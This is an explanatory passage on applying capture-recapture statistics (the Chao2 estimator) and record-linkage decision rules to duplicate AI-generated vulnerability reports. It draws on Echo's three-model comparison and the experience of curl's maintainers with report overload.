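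The estimate applies only if the next report comes from the same kind of search as the earlier ones. On 24 August 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model could find no more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. The security company AISLE then ran its own system, which produced 29 reports. AISLE discovered six flaws that received CVE numbers, according to the company's own account, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026).

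When several searches cover the same code, a team can use the overlap between them. The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimator for ecologists, now called Chao2, that needs to know only how many searches found each species. For flaws, let *m* be the number of searches, *S* the number of distinct flaws they found, *Q*₁ the number that exactly one search found and *Q*₂ the number that exactly two found. The estimated total, including the flaws nobody found, is

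$$S+\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

The searches have probably missed many flaws if most of those found turn up in only one search, but few if most turn up in two or more.

The formula comes from comparing three expected counts. Suppose that each search independently finds flaw *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. The expected numbers of flaws that no search, exactly one search and exactly two searches find are

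$$E_0=\sum_i(1-p_i)^m,\quad E_1=m\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{m-1},\quad E_2=\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^{m-2}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a sum of products can be, gives

$$\left(\frac{E_1}{m}\right)^2\le E_0\cdot\frac{2E_2}{m(m-1)}$$

Solving for *E*₀ gives a lower bound on the number of missed flaws. Replacing the expected counts in this bound with the observed ones gives the second term of Chao's formula. The bound equals the number of missed flaws when every flaw is equally easy to find. Otherwise, the formula tends to underestimate the total.

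### Three models and 121 issues

Chao2 applies well to a comparison published in November 2026 by Echo, a company that sells secured open-source software. Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects, with the same search framework and checks for each model. The models raised 446 findings, which filtering reduced to 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 came from only one model, 20 from two models and one from all three, according to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), which reprints Echo's press release.

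Only part of the fall from 446 to 121 comes from removing duplicates. Mitchell (2026) explains in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo also removed false positives, documented behaviour and issues that an attacker could not reach.

With Echo's counts, the second term of the formula is 2/3 × 100²/40, or about 167, so the Chao2 estimate of the total is about 288. The table shows how this estimate changes if some of the counts are wrong. The last three rows are hypothetical.

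| What is true of the 121 issues | Found by one model | Found by two | Found by three | Distinct | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo's counts are right | 100 | 20 | 1 | 121 | 288 |
| 20 single-model issues are 10 shared ones, described differently | 80 | 30 | 1 | 111 | 182 |
| 10 two-model issues are 20 different flaws | 120 | 10 | 1 | 131 | 611 |
| 24 single-model issues are false alarms | 76 | 20 | 1 | 97 | 193 |

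Ten false splits add only ten to the number of distinct issues but about 106 to the estimated total. Each one turns a shared finding into two unshared ones, which increases *Q*₁ and reduces *Q*₂. Ten false merges between models have the opposite effect and would leave more than 300 flaws out of the estimate.

The choice of 24 false alarms comes from Echo's own tests. The models rated 55 of the 121 issues High or Critical, and Echo tried to exploit each of the 55. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that the exploits failed completely for 13 issues, or about 24%, and did much less damage than the model had predicted for 11, while the other 31 issues kept their rating. But GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits, and Echo considered it the least reliable of the three models at judging what an attacker could exploit, so some of the 13 may be real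 flaws for which it wrote a poor exploit.

The ratings also show that using the highest severity in a group can overstate risk. GLM-5.3 rated one flaw Critical, Mythos rated it High and GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. After testing, Echo rated it Low.

### Where three models strain the estimate

Chao2 assumes that the set of flaws stays fixed, that the matching is correct, that the searches are independent and that each search is equally likely to find a given flaw. Echo gave every model the same version of the code, so the first assumption holds, but the other three are doubtful.

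If one model is much better than the rest, overlaps are rarer than the formula assumes, and the estimate of missed flaws is too high. Suppose three models find 80%, 10% and 10% of 100 flaws that are equally hard to find. Together they would miss about 16, but the formula would give an estimate of about 107. In Echo's test, Mythos had the most validated findings overall, while GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project.

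Specialisation has the same effect. If three models each searched a different third of the code and found every flaw there, no flaw would turn up twice. *Q*₂ would be zero and the formula would give no finite estimate, although nothing remained to find. Echo's researcher told Smith that only Mythos caught a flaw that lets 512 bytes of bad input crash a service. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for another kind of attack. SRLabs, a security research firm, separately compared four models and found that each was good at finding different classes of flaw.

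Shared blind spots, by contrast, lower the estimate. All three models used Echo's framework, which may have directed them to the same parts of the code, and their training data probably overlap. A flaw that every model misses isn't counted, so a low estimate can't show that the code is safe.

Echo presents the small overlap as evidence that different models find different flaws, which is also a reason to buy its multi-model service. But chance alone could produce almost the same numbers. If 288 flaws were equally easy to find and each model found a random sixth of them, we would expect 100 flaws found by one model, 20 by two and 1.3 by all three.

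Echo ran each model only once per project, so its results can't separate differences between models from differences between runs. Other vendors' tests suggest that runs vary a lot. Contrast Security found that three scanners agreed on 5% of their findings, but that one scanner, run three times on the same code, reproduced only 17% of its own. Snyk's repeated scans, described earlier, also varied widely. Running each model several times would show how much a second model adds beyond a second run of the first.

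All three models flagged eight findings in common, but only one of those remained after filtering, so agreement between models isn't proof of a vulnerability either.

The figure of 288 is therefore too fragile to use as a count of flaws. The comparison better supports a weaker claim, that one run of one model misses many flaws. Even without the estimator, the other models' results show that each model missed many of the issues on Echo's final list.

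### When poor matching still gives a good total

Matching errors do not always ruin an estimate of the total. *Theoretical Limits of Record Linkage and Microclustering* (Johndrow, Lum and Dunson, 2017) studies a problem that human rights groups face when they estimate deaths in a conflict from several incomplete lists. Accurate matching is often impossible because the records don't contain enough information. Even with no errors in the records, linking the US population by first and last name alone would get only about 28% of people right, because so many share a name.

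In one simulation, each person was a point on a line, and several databases each independently recorded or missed that person. About a quarter of the people appeared in no database. Each record gave the person's position with random error, and software assigned the record to the nearest person. As the errors grew, the software assigned far fewer records correctly. In a related test with the same range of error, the share of correct assignments fell from almost all to about 20%. Yet the estimates of how many people were missing from every database stayed about as accurate as before.

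A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and two independent searches find 300 each. The second search would find about 30% of the first search's flaws, or 90. The team would infer that the second search found about 30% of all the flaws, and would estimate the total as 300/0.3, or 1,000. Now suppose a useless matcher assigns each of the second search's reports to a different flaw at random. It would still assign about 90 of them to flaws that the first search had found, so the estimate would still be about 1,000, although almost every link would be wrong.

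The example works because the searches are independent and the false matches offset the true matches that the software missed. The matcher also needs a complete list of flaws to assign reports to, including those that neither search found. Johndrow and colleagues' software had such a list because it had every person's position, but a team looking for unknown bugs does not have one. If the team's matcher misses a third of the true matches between the two searches and makes no false ones, the overlap falls to 60 and the estimate rises to 1,500. The false splits in the Echo example are one-sided errors of this kind.

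In the simulation, only the estimated total was robust to matching errors. The estimated number of people in each combination of databases became less accurate as matching got worse. A maintainer deciding whether one fix resolves two reports needs those two reports to be matched correctly, even if the estimated total is accurate.

### What duplicates reveal about attackers

Many teams delete duplicate reports. This makes the estimates above unusable, because every flaw is left with a single report. Good–Turing would then put the chance of a new flaw at 100%, and Chao2 would have no shared findings to use. Linking duplicates instead keeps the list just as short and preserves the record of repeat reports.

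Duplicates also provide evidence about danger, because if two people find a flaw independently, an attacker could probably find it too. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026), Clemens Lang of Red Hat's cryptography team wrote that separate groups using language models were reporting the same issues within the embargo period, when maintainers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. Lang cited this in support of another contributor's view that maintainers should treat flaws found by language models as already public. The Linux kernel project's rule for bugs found with AI help is based on the same premise.

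The curl project has had a similar experience. Stenberg attributes duplicates to several people running the same tools (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026). His blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes duplicates so detailed that he doubts people could have written them unaided. When Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November, he thought that others would probably have found them anyway (*curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026).

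In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues that secrecy matters much less now because attackers can use their own language models to find the same flaws.

This can be consistent with Echo's finding that models barely overlap if many people are searching. In Echo's results, when one model found an issue, the chance that a given other model had also found it was about 16%. If ten other people each had an independent 16% chance of finding it, the probability that at least one would is about 83%.

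Some flaws are much easier to find than others, so the true probability is lower for obscure flaws and higher for obvious ones. The number of reports for each flaw helps indicate how easy it is to find. A flaw that five unconnected people report in one week probably needs a faster fix than an equally severe one that a single researcher found after months of work.

How strongly a duplicate report suggests that others could find the same flaw depends on where the report came from. If one person submits a flaw through two accounts, the second report is no evidence of rediscovery. If two people find a flaw with the same tool, others with that tool may find it too, but it may still be hard to find by other methods. A linked record should therefore include the reporter, the date and the tool. Stenberg notes that curl's reporters rarely say which model they used, so the project can't always tell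 whether two reports came from the same tool.

A lack of duplicate reports is weak evidence of safety, because attackers who find a flaw have no reason to report it. The accounts from Red Hat and curl also describe what maintainers noticed and do not measure how often flaws are rediscovered. They are a reason to keep duplicate reports, which a project could use to begin measuring this.

### When to merge

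A matcher can seldom be certain, so a team needs a rule for deciding when two reports are similar enough to merge. Let *p* be the probability that they describe the same flaw, *c*ₘ the cost of a false merge and *c*ₛ the cost of a false split. Merging costs (1 − *p*)*c*ₘ on average, because it is a mistake only if the flaws differ. Keeping the reports apart costs *pc*ₛ on average. Merging is cheaper when

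$$(1-p)c_m<pc_s,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c_m}{c_m+c_s}$$

If a false merge and a false split are equally harmful, the threshold for merging is a 50% probability that the two outputs or actions are the same. If a false merge is twenty times as harmful, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. For software that only warns an agent that it may be repeating itself, a false merge does little harm, and the threshold could be well below 50%.

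Figures from Contrast Security give a rough idea of the cost of a false split. One AI scan cost about $315, but checking its findings cost about $128,000, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*. According to Stenberg's slides, there were 3,560 findings and the estimate allowed 30 minutes for each, so checking cost about $36 per finding. If reading a duplicate also costs $36, a 95% threshold for merging implies that a false merge costs only about $700.

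For a serious vulnerability, that is probably far too little. Suppose a false merge leaves a flaw unfixed, and the flaw has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss. The expected cost of the false merge is then $10,000, and the threshold rises to 99.6%. But if each duplicate takes a full working day to check, at the same hourly rate, the threshold falls to about 95%. Stenberg says a curl report takes hours to days of work.

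False merges are especially harmful just after a fix. Stenberg (2026) observes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that whenever curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. A report about such a gap will closely resemble the original report, so a maintainer could easily close it as a duplicate.

Asking a person to compare the reports is often better than either merging them or keeping them apart without a check. Suppose the loss is 1 unit for a false split, 20 for a false merge and 0.5 for a reliable human check. Merging without a check has the lowest expected loss when *p*, the probability that the reports count as the same, is above 97.5%. Keeping them apart has the lowest when *p* is below 50%, and checking has the lowest between those figures. These are the same three zones as in Fellegi and Sunter's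 rule, with thresholds calculated directly from the losses.

The formula treats each pair of reports separately, but a wrong link between two large groups can affect many other reports, as explained in the section on matching, so *c*ₘ should be higher for such links. The formula also needs realistic probabilities. A similarity score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that two reports describe the same flaw, so a team has to check a labelled sample to learn how often pairs with that score match.

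### When reviewers run out of time

One objection to a threshold of 95% or more is that it leaves many reports unmerged, and reviewers who run out of time miss flaws too. The curl project, for example, was receiving more than one security report a day in May 2026, double the rate of 2025, according to daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure*. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, records about ten a day during one week in October.

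Maintainers could once have ignored many AI-generated vulnerability reports, because earlier AI tools often invented flaws. Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that reports of invented flaws have almost disappeared. The reports are now mostly accurate, though far too long, and ignoring them would leave real vulnerabilities unfixed.

Large backlogs exist elsewhere too. Outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidate vulnerabilities in Anthropic's November totals. Markovic reports that the average application Contrast Security monitors has 106 known findings in its own code, and that its developers fix 3.4 a month. At that rate they would take about 31 months to clear the list, even if no new findings arrived.

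When reviewers can't read everything, false splits become more expensive, because each duplicate may take the place of a different flaw. Suppose 300 reports describe 120 flaws, and one critical flaw has only a single report. A matcher reduces the reports to about 120 groups, but has a 10% chance of wrongly merging the critical report into another group. If reviewers pick reports or groups at random, the chance that they read the critical report is:

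| Reports the team can read | No merging | Duplicates deleted | Duplicates linked and read last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 200 | 67% | 90% | 94% |
| 300 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

When reviewers have time for only 100 reports, a matcher that makes mistakes is much better than none, but when they have time for all 300, deleting the reports it marks as duplicates does harm. In the last column, reviewers read one report from each group first and then use any remaining time on the others. This is at least as good as deletion in every row, because reviewers can still get to a wrongly merged report.

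So the reply is a good argument for grouping reports automatically, and for lowering the threshold when a team is overloaded, but a poor argument for deleting reports. Linking reports also makes a false merge less harmful, since somebody can still discover the mistake. If the harm falls from twenty times that of a false split to four times, the threshold drops from 95% to 80%.

Merging will solve only part of the problem, because many of the reports are not duplicates. Of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's service sent to curl, the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four. Even perfect matching would have left them with 41 genuine problems, assuming each was different. Most of the wasted effort came from treating ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, so better severity ratings would have helped more than merging. These figures don't measure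 the share of curl's total workload that comes from duplicates.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly. Stenberg says overload was the only reason for the change. He hopes more people will help to assess and fix the flaws, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit them. Public reports should also reduce duplication, because researchers can see what others have submitted.
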